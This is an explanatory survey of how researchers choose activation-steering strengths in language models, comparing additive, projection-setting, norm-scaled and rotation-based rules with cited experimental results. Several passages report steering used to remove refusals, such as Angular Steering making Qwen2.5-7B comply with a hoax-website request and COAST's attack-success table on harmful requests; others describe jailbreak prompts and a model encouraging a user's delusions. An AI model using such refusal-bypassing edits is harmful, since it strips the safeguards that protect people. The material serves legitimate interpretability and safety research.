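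Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, compared adding and setting with the same direction, layer and strength. They steered three text-to-speech models, which produce audio one token at a time, along a direction for speaking rate. The direction came from the same recordings played slower and faster. Their unit is half the distance between the average projections for slow and fast speech, counted from neutral speech. These are the results at −2:

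| Model | Word errors, no steering | Word errors, adding | Word errors, setting | Never finished, adding | Never finished, setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6% | 86.1% | 8.6% | 92% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | 13.5% | 40.6% | 9.1% | 25% | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 16.2% | 0% | 0% |

Setting the projection slowed the speech from about 3.5 words per second to between 2.1 and 2.5. Verdini and colleagues attribute the failures of adding a constant to the same build-up as in the Eiffel Tower example, since the constant is still added when the speech is already slow. When they steered toward fast speech, adding made the voice speed up throughout a long sentence, while setting the projection brought it to a faster rate within a few words and kept it there. This pattern stayed the same when they restored each activation's original length after the edit, so the extra length did not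 cause it.

The experiment shows the benefit of a fixed end point more than the benefit of one within the usual range. The averages for slow and fast speech are two units apart, with neutral speech between them, so a target of −2 lies beyond the average for slow speech. At moderate targets, which rule worked better depended on the model.

### Counting in standard deviations

An early method took its unit from the natural spread of activations but still added a constant. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They worked on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each add a small contribution to the residual stream. For every head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then steered the 48 heads with the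 best probes by adding

α · σ · θ

to each head's output. Here θ is the unit-length direction from the average false answer to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's projections on it.

They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones to score the model, since a model can be perfectly truthful by always declining to comment. The score rose and then fell as α grew. They chose α = 15 from this sweep, but 20 was best in a later comparison of directions. At 20, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, and the cross-entropy loss on web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41.

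These strengths push the heads' activations far outside their usual range. On a bell curve, fewer than one value in a million lies more than five standard deviations from the average. Because σ is measured over true and false answers together, the gap between the two groups' average activations cannot exceed about 2σ when the groups are about equal in size. A coefficient of 15 therefore adds at least seven times that gap.

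The model may tolerate this for two reasons. Li and colleagues measured σ only at the last token of each answer, and projections may vary more at other tokens. The 48 heads are also a small fraction of the model's 1,024, so an extreme value in each may add up to a moderate change in the residual stream. When they steered all the heads at once, the best α fell to 5, which fits the second explanation.

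### Moving one distribution onto another

A researcher can map the whole distribution of activations for ordinary text onto the distribution for the concept, instead of moving every activation by the same amount or to the same point. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) call their version Linear-AcT in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. It treats each neuron (each entry of the activation vector) separately. They record the neuron's values on hundreds of sentences without the concept and as many with it, sort both lists, and pair the values by rank, lowest with lowest. They then fit a straight line, ωa + β, that predicts the value with the concept from the paired value without it, a.

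Suppose a neuron averages 2 with a standard deviation of 4 on ordinary text, and 14 with a standard deviation of 2 on text about the concept. If both follow bell curves, the line maps an activation a to approximately 0.5a + 13. It sends 2 to 14 and 6 to 16, so a value one standard deviation above the old average lands one standard deviation above the new one. Adding 12 would have sent 6 to 18, two standard deviations above the new average. The two simpler rules are special cases of this line, since a slope of 1 adds a constant and a slope of 0 sets every activation to the same target.

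The strength λ says how much of the journey to make:

(1 − λ) a + λ (ωa + β)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the neuron's values unchanged, and setting it to 1 moves them fully to the concept's distribution. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already applied, so that each map takes the earlier changes into account. When they remove a concept, they also leave unchanged any value outside the range in their sample, because the fitted line would be a guess there.

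In a test with seven concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the effect of Linear-AcT peaked at a strength of about 1, where the concept typically appeared in 87% of the generated sentences. Beyond 1, the concept became rarer and the text quickly got worse. For Linear-AcT, the strength at which the activation should land in its usual range was thus a good predictor of the best strength. Mean-AcT, which simply shifts the activation by the difference between the averages, peaked at about 2.5 instead.

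On toxicity and truthfulness, however, the simple shift did nearly as well, with both methods at a strength of 1:

| Test | No steering | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

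Matching the spread therefore added little on these tasks. The larger practical gain is that a given strength means the same thing across models and tasks. In the same experiments, a version of Inference-Time Intervention needed a strength of 8 for toxicity in Gemma, 3 for toxicity in Llama, 2 for truthfulness and about 5 for the seven concepts.

### Keeping more of the activation in range

An activation can be unusual even when each neuron or projection has a normal value. Suppose the projections onto two perpendicular directions have a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary text, so they are usually high or low together. Both are one standard deviation below average for some token, and steering raises only the first to one standard deviation above. Each value is still common, but the pair almost never occurs in ordinary text.

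The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of projections is, in standard deviations from the average, taking into account the correlations between them. If the data are bell-shaped, about 95% of ordinary tokens lie within a distance of 2.45 for two projections. The steered token in this example lies at 4.5.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use this distance to choose the coefficient for each token. They collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour by itself, and do the same for prompts on which it doesn't. They compress the activations to the few directions that hold 40% of the variance, because distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions. The coefficient is then

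the largest α for which the distance of h + αv from the behaviour's average is at most ε

where ε is the 95th percentile of the distances. Finding α takes one quadratic equation. If no α brings the activation within the limit, they use the one that brings it closest. They steer only at layers where the vector separates the two sets of prompts well.

With two uncorrelated directions, an activation that is average in the second direction can go 2.45 standard deviations beyond the behaviour's average along the steering vector. One that is 2 standard deviations off in the second direction can go only 1.41 standard deviations beyond it. The method thus moves the activation to the far edge of the usual range, and that edge is closer to the behaviour's average when the activation is unusual in other directions.

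Vogels and colleagues tested it on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, or, if negative, the share of good answers that it spoils. These are the averages over the six models on three open-ended tasks:

| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Difference of means, coefficient 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
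| Difference of means, coefficient 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The comparison supports In-Distribution Steering less strongly than it appears to. The fixed method was tested at only two coefficients, too few for a proper sweep. In Gemma 2 2B, the average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering and 0.08 for the fixed coefficient of 1, so part of the advantage may come from steering more. On refusal, a fixed coefficient of 1 scored 0.84 and had lower perplexity than In-Distribution Steering, which scored 0.86.

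MERA did poorly in this experiment, where it raised each projection to at least a fixed level. Vogels and colleagues had calibrated that level on a dataset of spam text messages, and when they used it for refusal, Gemma 2 2B repeated fragments of words. A level that suits one steering vector and one kind of text may be far from the usual range for another.

Even In-Distribution Steering checks only part of the activation. It drops directions that hold 60% of the variance, and it estimates the usual range from the last token of a prompt, although it also steers the tokens that follow.

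### Acting only when the projection is too low

For safety, it can be enough to stop a model from leaving a good state. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, do this with activation capping. Their steering vector is the average activation when a model answers as its usual assistant self, minus the average when it plays other characters, such as a ghost or a bard. Models that had moved away from the assistant end were more likely to give harmful answers. The rule is

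h → h − v̂ · min(v̂ · h − τ, 0)

If the projection is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is below τ, the rule raises it to τ.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 responses in which the models acted as the assistant or as a character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average projection for the assistant's responses. Since the assistant is near one end of this axis, they presumably counted percentiles from that end, but anyone who repeats the method should check the direction.

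A floor at the assistant's average projection affects more of its ordinary responses than the word "capping" suggests. If the projections are distributed symmetrically around that average, about half of those responses fall below the floor. If the distribution is normal, the floor would raise the average projection by a small amount, 0.4 standard deviations.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. It did so without a loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The settings were chosen on the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. In separate simulated conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions about having awakened the model. The baseline was the unsteered model,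 so the result does not establish that capping works better than steering with a well-tuned constant coefficient.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a different floor for the cosine between the activation and a direction for coherent English. It measures this cosine both when the model describes a concept and when it acts the concept out, then sets the floor at the midpoint between the tails of the two distributions. Unlike a floor at the average, this should leave most normal activations unchanged.

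### A fixed coefficient against two target-based rules

Herbster and colleagues steered models toward honesty or compassion despite bad instructions. They compared a fixed coefficient with two rules that depend on the projection. Both rules act only on tokens whose projection is below a boundary m, which comes from a classifier trained on good and bad responses.

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) sets the projection of each of these tokens to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for good responses. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects each projection across the boundary m by adding 2α(m − v̂ · h), where v̂ · h is the token's current projection. If m = 8 and α = 1, projections of 2 and 7 become 14 and 9. If α = 3, they become 38 and 13. StMP therefore has no fixed target, and at large α the tokens that had the lowest projections end up with the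 highest.

These are the best settings for Llama-3.3-70B. Without steering, both traits scored about 25 under the bad instructions, and normal MMLU accuracy was 82%.

| Goal | Method | α | Trait | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fixed coefficient | 4 | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty | StTP | 36 | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Honesty | StMP | 4 | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion | Fixed coefficient | 2 | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
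| Compassion | StTP | 24 | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Compassion | StMP | 3 | 71 | 95 | 82% |

The target-based rules did not produce more of the trait overall than the fixed coefficient. In Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed coefficient was clearly best for honesty, scoring 80 against 66 for StTP and 54 for StMP, while both target-based rules were better for compassion. The target-based rules did preserve more, StMP most of all, and StMP also avoided the growing repetition that the fixed coefficient caused in long conversations.

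Herbster and colleagues also measured how far the projections moved over the first 50 tokens of each response. For honesty, the target-based rules moved them about a third as far as the fixed coefficient did, and for compassion, orders of magnitude less. A likely reason is that once a reply has started well, most of its tokens are above the boundary and need no change.

They then measured how unnatural the steered answers were by calculating their cross-entropy under the unsteered model given good instructions. For both target-based rules, cross-entropy was lowest near the best setting. The same was true of the fixed coefficient for compassion, but for honesty, cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients.

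The models' abilities held up well except under StTP for honesty, which lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 16 points. The boundary came from honest and dishonest answers about the model's own mistakes. Exam questions are neither, but in Llama their tokens happened to fall around or below the boundary, so StTP changed them strongly when they needed no correction. This did not happen in Qwen, which lost 0.6 points. A rule meant to act only on abnormal tokens needs neutral text in its calibration data.

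StTP's best targets are also 24 to 36 standard deviations above the average for good responses. These standard deviations are for averages over whole responses, which vary much less than single tokens do. If the tokens in a 360-token reply varied independently, the standard deviation of single tokens would be 19 times as large, and a target 24 standard deviations above the average would be only 1.3 single-token standard deviations above it. Real tokens are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher. Placing single tokens in their usual range requires measuring the spread over single tokens.

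The experiment also doesn't show why the two rules did less damage than the fixed coefficient. The rules differ from it both in where they move a token's activation and in which tokens they skip, and no test separated the effects of these differences.

### When a normal value is too weak

A layer can contain information about a property without later layers using it. Verdini and colleagues could read speaking rate from the activations at almost every depth, but setting the projection changed the speech only when they did it in the middle layers. So a target taken from real slow speech would have almost no effect at the wrong layer.

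Even at suitable layers, a stronger intervention may help. When Vogels and colleagues loosened their distance limit, steering became slightly more successful. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp SAE features above their observed range, perhaps because one direction represents only part of a concept.

Besides raising the target, steering more layers or more tokens can help. Lu and colleagues needed to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and settled on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Later layers can move the projection away again after a single correction. Like the fixed coefficient, StTP worked much better when Herbster and colleagues also steered the prompt, which raised Llama's honesty score to 77, compared with 42 without it.

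## Does scaling by the activation's length carry over between layers and models?

Scaling the steering vector by the activation's length removes one of the largest differences between models, and a strength set this way carries over fairly well from one model to another. In one benchmark with carefully made steering vectors, the median best strength was 0.6 to 0.7 times the activation's length in all three models. The best strength varies much more between individual concepts, and the little evidence available suggests that it does not carry over well between layers of the same model.

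### Adding a fraction of the activation's length

Norm-scaled steering replaces an activation h with

h + η‖h‖ v̂

where v̂ is the unit-length steering vector and η is the relative strength, the ratio that Raj reports next to each coefficient. Setting η to 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation.

A steering vector of fixed length could ruin the output at one layer and hardly change it at another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the residual activation is roughly equal to the layer number, so a vector of length 8 is 1.6 times as long as the activation at layer 5 but 0.27 times as long at layer 30. After normalization, the original content keeps 53% of its usual strength at layer 5 and 97% at layer 30.

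The formula can use each token's own norm, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, or the layer's average norm, as in Raj's ratio. Suppose the average is 60 and two tokens have norms of 40 and 80. An intervention of half the average norm has size 30, which is 75% of the first token's norm and 38% of the second's. Using each token's own norm gives sizes of 20 and 40, which are 50% of the respective norms.

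### From relative strength to angle

If h is perpendicular to v̂, the original activation and the added vector form the two short sides of a right triangle, with lengths ‖h‖ and η‖h‖, and the steered activation is the hypotenuse. Steering therefore turns the activation by an angle θ = arctan(η).

| Relative strength η | Turn | Cosine with the steering vector afterwards | Length compared with before |
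|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 84° | 1.00 | 10.05 |

Normalization discards the activation's length, so what the next layer receives depends on how far steering turns the activation. Steering by half the activation's norm turns it by 27°, and increasing that to the full norm turns it by only 18° more. The turn never reaches 90°, where the activation would point exactly along v̂. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* shows that the output would then no longer depend on the prompt.

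If the activation already makes some other angle φ with v̂, the turn satisfies

tan(turn) = η sin φ / (1 + η cos φ)

With η = 0.5, an activation at 60° from v̂ turns by 19°, and one at 120° turns by 30°. An activation that already points along v̂ only gets longer. With η = 1, steering halves the angle with v̂, because the sum of two vectors of equal length points midway between them. The activations of tokens that already express the concept therefore turn less, although their projection onto v̂ still rises by η‖h‖.

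### Rotating without changing the length

Some methods set the angle directly and keep the length fixed. The simplest is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which moves a vector along the shortest arc towards another. For unit-length vectors ĥ and v̂ at an angle φ, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives the formula

slerp(ĥ, v̂, t) = cos(tφ) ĥ + sin(tφ) e

where e = (v̂ − cos φ · ĥ) / sin φ is the unit-length part of v̂ at right angles to ĥ. The user sets t, the fraction of the angle to cover. Multiplying the result by ‖h‖ restores the original length.

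The user can instead choose a target cosine c with the steering vector. The result is then

c v̂ + √(1 − c²) u

where u is the part of ĥ perpendicular to v̂, scaled to length 1. Another option, which Aparin and Gaintseva call Additive Spherical, turns every activation by the same angle.

| Rule | Setting | Activation at 80° moves to | Activation at 100° moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-scaled addition | η = 1 | 40° | 50° |
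| Slerp by a fraction | t = 0.5 | 40° | 50° |
| Slerp to a target cosine | c = 0.71 | 45° | 45° |
| Fixed turn | 45° | 35° | 55° |

The first two rows give the same directions, but addition also makes the activations 53% and 29% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that addition is identical to rotation if it reaches the same cosine and the original length is then restored. So any difference between the two methods at the same final angle must come from length. Later layers add outputs of limited size to the residual stream, and these change a longer activation proportionally less. At η = 0.5, though, a perpendicular activation becomes only 12% longer, so the difference at moderate strengths should usually be small.

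The fraction t can also differ from token to token. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes Spherical Steering, which chooses t by comparing how well the activation matches v̂ and the opposite direction, −v̂. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method rotates the activation only when this comparison sufficiently favours −v̂.

### Angular Steering

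Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane. The first axis of the plane, b₁, is the steering vector. The second, b₂, comes from the main way in which steering vectors for the same behaviour differ from layer to layer. If p is the part of h in this plane, the rule is

h → h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The user sets θ between 0° and 360°. An adaptive version changes only activations with a positive projection on b₁. Both versions act after each normalization step, on the input to the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

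Vu and Nguyen steered refusal in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, testing angles at 10° intervals. As the angle θ moved through the full circle, the models changed from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, refused to create a hoax website at 20° and complied at 200°. With the adaptive version, benchmark accuracy mostly stayed near its usual level at all angles, except in Qwen2.5-3B, where it fell between 160° and 280°. The version that rotates every activation often made the two 3B models incoherent.

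The angle θ is measured within the plane, not between the whole activation and the steering vector. The final cosine with b₁ is cos θ · ‖p‖/‖h‖, so it can't exceed the share of the activation's length that already lies in the plane. If that share is 10%, the highest possible cosine is 0.10. Norm-scaled addition with η = 0.5 reaches a cosine of about 0.45 if the activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, and more if it starts better aligned.

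This limit helps explain why the method rarely breaks the model, and why it may work better for refusal than for introducing new topics. The activation for a harmful request should already have a large refusal component that the rotation can redirect, but the activation for a neutral request may have almost no component in the plane for an unrelated topic. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Angular Steering raised Gemma 2 9B's score for introducing unrelated concepts only from 0.17 to 0.25 out of 2.

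### COAST

Many different activations have the same length and the same cosine with the steering vector. Slerp chooses the one nearest to the original. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that the nearest may not be the least harmful, because a change in some directions disturbs more features than a change of the same size in others. Their method, COAST, chooses the activation x that minimizes

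(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

among those with the required length and cosine. The matrix Σ comes from 100,000 tokens of web text. Apart from a constant factor, the expression is the average of (g · (x − h))² over the activations g on that text, all scaled to length 1. The user sets only the target cosine, as in slerp.

COAST penalizes changes most in the directions where ordinary activations are largest. The Mahalanobis distance, which Vogels and colleagues used to keep activations in their usual range, does nearly the opposite. Suppose activations average zero in two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. COAST's penalty for a change of 5 is 100 times larger in the first direction than in the second, but the change is only half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. COAST can therefore push an activation outside its natural range in a direction where ordinary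 text produces little activation. Whether this is safe depends on how strongly later layers respond to that direction.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. These are averages over a sweep of angles from 0° to 180°:

| Model | Successful attacks, slerp | Successful attacks, COAST | Accuracy, slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
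|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The two methods are nearly equal, as expected, because COAST starts from slerp's answer and takes a single optimization step. Both also received the same target at each nominal angle, but the actual rotations were much smaller. To avoid large changes to unrelated tokens, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the target cosine by the size of the token's existing cosine. If a token starts with a cosine of 0.1, a nominal 0° leaves it unchanged, 90° turns it by about 6° and 180° turns it by about 11°. The experiment therefore shows little about how the methods compare at large rotations.

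COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than plain addition at the same attack success. But only slerp and COAST used the small, token-dependent targets, while addition used whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10, so part of the advantage could come from those targets instead of from keeping the length fixed. COAST also had up to 30 points higher attack success than Angular Steering. That comparison is uneven too, because Angular Steering used one steering vector at all layers and the other methods had a separate one for each position.

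Nguyen and colleagues also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their measure of damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B. But the points came from different steering strengths, so almost any measure that grows with the size of the intervention would correlate with falling accuracy.

### Is the best fraction stable?

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* offers a better test of norm scaling, because it compares four kinds of steering vector and adds them all with the same code. It varied η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 at one layer near the middle of each model. The main test used 50 concepts, with ten instructions per concept, and the three scores from the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

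The paper's own method, CCS, starts with the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts. It then keeps only the part in directions where texts about the concept vary more than other texts. In Gemma 2 9B, this vector scored 0.84 out of 2 at its best strengths, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary difference of means and 1.03 for a request in the prompt. The choice of direction therefore still made a large difference when strength was measured in the same unit.

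The paper lists the best η for every concept. These are the medians and the numbers of concepts with a best η between 0.5 and 0.7:

| Model and layer | CCS, median | CCS, 0.5 to 0.7 | Difference of means, median | Difference of means, 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.6 | 37 of 50 | 0.5 | 16 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 21 | 0.6 | 32 of 50 | 0.75 | 9 of 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 0.7 | 31 of 50 | 0.7 | 13 of 50 |

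For CCS, a starting value of 0.6 would be close to the best for about two thirds of the concepts in each model. It is also close to half the activation's norm, which worked for the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama. Raw coefficients could not have carried over between these models, because their norms differ by a large factor.

The remaining third still matters, because even with CCS the best η ranged from 0 to 0.9 in Llama, from 0.2 to 1 in Qwen and from 0.1 to 1 in Gemma. For words about representation, the best η was 0.5 in Llama, 0.2 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each η was chosen using only ten instructions and not tested on others.

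The best η was far less consistent for the difference-of-means vectors. In 32 of the 150 cases, it was 0.1, the lowest value above zero. This may be because many of these vectors had little useful effect at any strength, and the weakest setting did the least harm. In another 20 cases, the best η was 1, the top of the range, so a higher value might have worked better.

Results on truthfulness suggest that some differences between models are real. In the paper, the best η for the difference of means was the same on two separate parts of the questions: 0.7 in Llama, 0.6 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma. For a perpendicular activation, these are turns of 35°, 31° and 22°. But for Angular Steering, the best angle in Llama was 300° on one part and 50° on the other, so a rotation angle can be hard to choose reliably even though it has no units to convert between models.

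A fraction that works for a first reply may also fail later in a conversation. The paper tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, using strengths chosen on the first turn. With CCS, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 93% to 80%. With the difference of means, it fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the model began to repeat itself.

None of these results tests whether a fraction carries over between layers of the same model, but *Look Before You Steer* gives some evidence. Every attempt to steer SAE features at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model failed, producing incoherent text. The paper attributes the failure to the residual norm, which was about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, so that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force. This explanation makes sense only if the coefficients were multiples of the norm, since a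 raw coefficient would have added the same length at both layers. If they were, the relative strength was the same at both layers and didn't carry over.

In a 9-billion-parameter model, most features at layer 36 instead needed coefficients above the highest one tested. Both layers are close to the output, so few layers remain to turn the added vector into coherent text. Fractions may carry over better between middle layers, but these experiments don't establish that.

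### Why equal fractions can be unequal interventions

The residual norm is the length of the whole activation, so it doesn't show how much activations naturally vary along a particular steering direction. Suppose the norm is 60, and text about weddings differs from ordinary text by 12 along the wedding vector, while text about commas differs by 3 along the comma vector. Setting η to 0.5 adds a vector of length 30 in both cases, which is 2.5 times the usual difference for weddings and 10 times for commas.

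In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the residual norm is about seven times the difference between class means, so a steering vector half as long as the norm would add about 3.5 times that difference. Text often deteriorates at a few times the difference, so an η that worked well for the concepts in the CCS test could be too large here.

A fraction η of the activation's norm carries over from one layer to another only if the concept's natural range grows in proportion to the norm. If the norm grows from 20 to 80 and the difference between class means grows from 4 to 16, η = 0.5 adds 2.5 times that difference at both layers. If the difference grows only to 8, the same η adds 5 times the difference at the later layer.

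Relative strength also includes every part of the added vector, even parts unrelated to the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tested this by taking about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from a single group of topics. A steering vector made without CCS's filter then had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for that topic, so its component in all other directions was only about 53% of its length. At η = 0.6, that component is about 0.32 times the activation's length. The unfiltered vector's benchmark score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The filtered vector had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.54.

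For a difference-of-means vector v, the ratio ‖v‖/‖h‖ is the η that adds exactly one difference between class means, and a researcher can compute it before steering. In the example above, the ratio is 0.2 for weddings and 0.05 for commas, so a sweep for commas should start at a quarter of the strength used for weddings.

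## How is a strength found by a sweep, and can one strength suit every prompt?

A sweep finds a good average strength by running the steered model at many strengths and scoring the results. No single strength suits every prompt, because a setting that does nothing to one answer can ruin another. Some rules adjust the strength for each prompt or token. Their gains over a well-tuned constant strength range from almost nothing to cutting the unwanted behaviour by more than half, but several published comparisons don't include a well-tuned constant.

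### Running a sweep

A sweep tests a grid of steering strengths, which can sensibly be expressed as fractions of the residual norm or multiples of the difference between class means. The grid should include zero and continue until the text clearly degrades, because otherwise the best strength may lie beyond its end. The ceiling α* proposed in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* can serve as the upper limit. Spacing the strengths by equal ratios, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, covers a wide range with few runs. A finer grid around the best of these can then find narrow ranges of effective strengths, such as the one for the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini.

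At each strength, the researcher scores the target behaviour and the quality of the output separately, on the same prompts. The final result should be measured on different prompts from those used to choose the strength. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried nine layers and four strengths on 50 examples. Among the combinations that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score, they chose the one with the highest target score. They took their final measurements on other examples.

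Testing the selected combination on a fresh set of prompts removes a large bias. Suppose all 36 combinations truly succeed on half of all prompts. With 50 prompts, each measured success rate has a standard error of 7 points, so the best of the 36 would appear to succeed about 65% of the time if the errors were independent. The real bias is smaller because all combinations are tested on the same prompts, which makes their errors partly correlated.

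Sampling adds more noise, so the whole measurement needs repeating. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports averages over three runs with different random seeds. On a helpfulness test with Mistral 7B, the two best methods beat the unsteered model's answers 57.1% and 54.8% of the time. The standard deviations between runs were 3.3 and 3.9 points, so a single run could easily have reversed the order of the two methods.

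The most informative result of a sweep is the whole trade-off curve, with the target on one axis and quality on the other. The best points form the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on one score without doing worse on the other. Readers can then apply their own limit on how much quality to lose.

### Combining the scores

Choosing a strength automatically requires a single number, and the way of averaging can decide the result. In this invented example, a judge scores the concept, the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, as in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues:

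| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The arithmetic mean selects the unsteered model, which gets full marks for two scores without ever mentioning the concept. The harmonic mean of three scores a, b and c is

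3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and counts as zero if any of them is zero. It selects a strength of 0.5, where all three scores are reasonable.

The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lowest score, so it is sensitive to noise in that score. At a strength of 0.25, raising the concept score by 0.1 would lift the harmonic mean from 0.49 to 0.68, while raising fluency by 0.1 would lift it only to 0.50. With a handful of answers per strength, one chance mention of the concept can change which strength scores highest.

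### When methods get unequal tuning

How much one steering method outperforms another can depend on the strength used to compare them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tests a correction that is meant to stop steering toward one value from changing others. On Llama 3.2 3B, the corrected method beat plain addition on the main score by 7.3 points at a strength of 15 and by 21.0 points, almost three times as much, at a strength of 45.

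Testing each method at a single setting sometimes doesn't show which is better. In a detoxification test on Falcon-7B in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Contrastive Activation Addition lowered toxicity from 0.255 to 0.076 but raised perplexity from 15 to 76. The paper's own method, COBRAS, lowered toxicity to 0.138 and left perplexity at 15. A smaller coefficient for Contrastive Activation Addition would probably have led to higher toxicity and much lower perplexity, so these results don't show which method is better at equal perplexity.

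A comparison of steering methods is fairer when each method gets a grid that runs from no effect to clear damage, the same number of trials, and the same limit on lost quality. Using the same grid for every method doesn't make the comparison fair if the methods use different units. Coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 may bracket the best value for one steering vector and miss it for another that is five times shorter.

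### How much prompts differ

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the coefficient that made the model include the tower in its business ideas also turned its answer to "Who are you?" into gibberish.

Steering moves some prompts away from the target. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls these anti-steerable and found that they made up almost half of the inputs in many datasets. Superficial features of the multiple-choice questions, such as whether option A or option B showed the behaviour, explained much of the variation. Braun made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but 29% to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% on individual datasets.

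Raising the coefficient is the wrong response to an anti-steerable prompt, because it usually increases the movement in the wrong direction. Averaging over prompts in a sweep can hide this, since large gains on some prompts can outweigh losses on others. Checking the training examples gives some warning, as *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found fewer anti-steerable samples when the activation differences between individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) draws the strength from a distribution that depends on how similar the steering vector is to a concept vector computed for the prompt.

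### Steering the tokens that need it

Many prompts need no steering at all. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train classifiers to recognize the tokens that do. To reduce toxicity, they use 32 toxic sentences, 32 harmless sentences that show where steering should lead, and 32 harmless sentences that it should leave alone. At each layer, they average the activations over each sentence, compress the averages to five numbers, and train a classifier to separate the toxic sentences from the ones to leave alone. For a token with activation h, its output is

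g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w and b are learned. This number lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. For additive steering, the rule becomes

h → h + g(h) · λv

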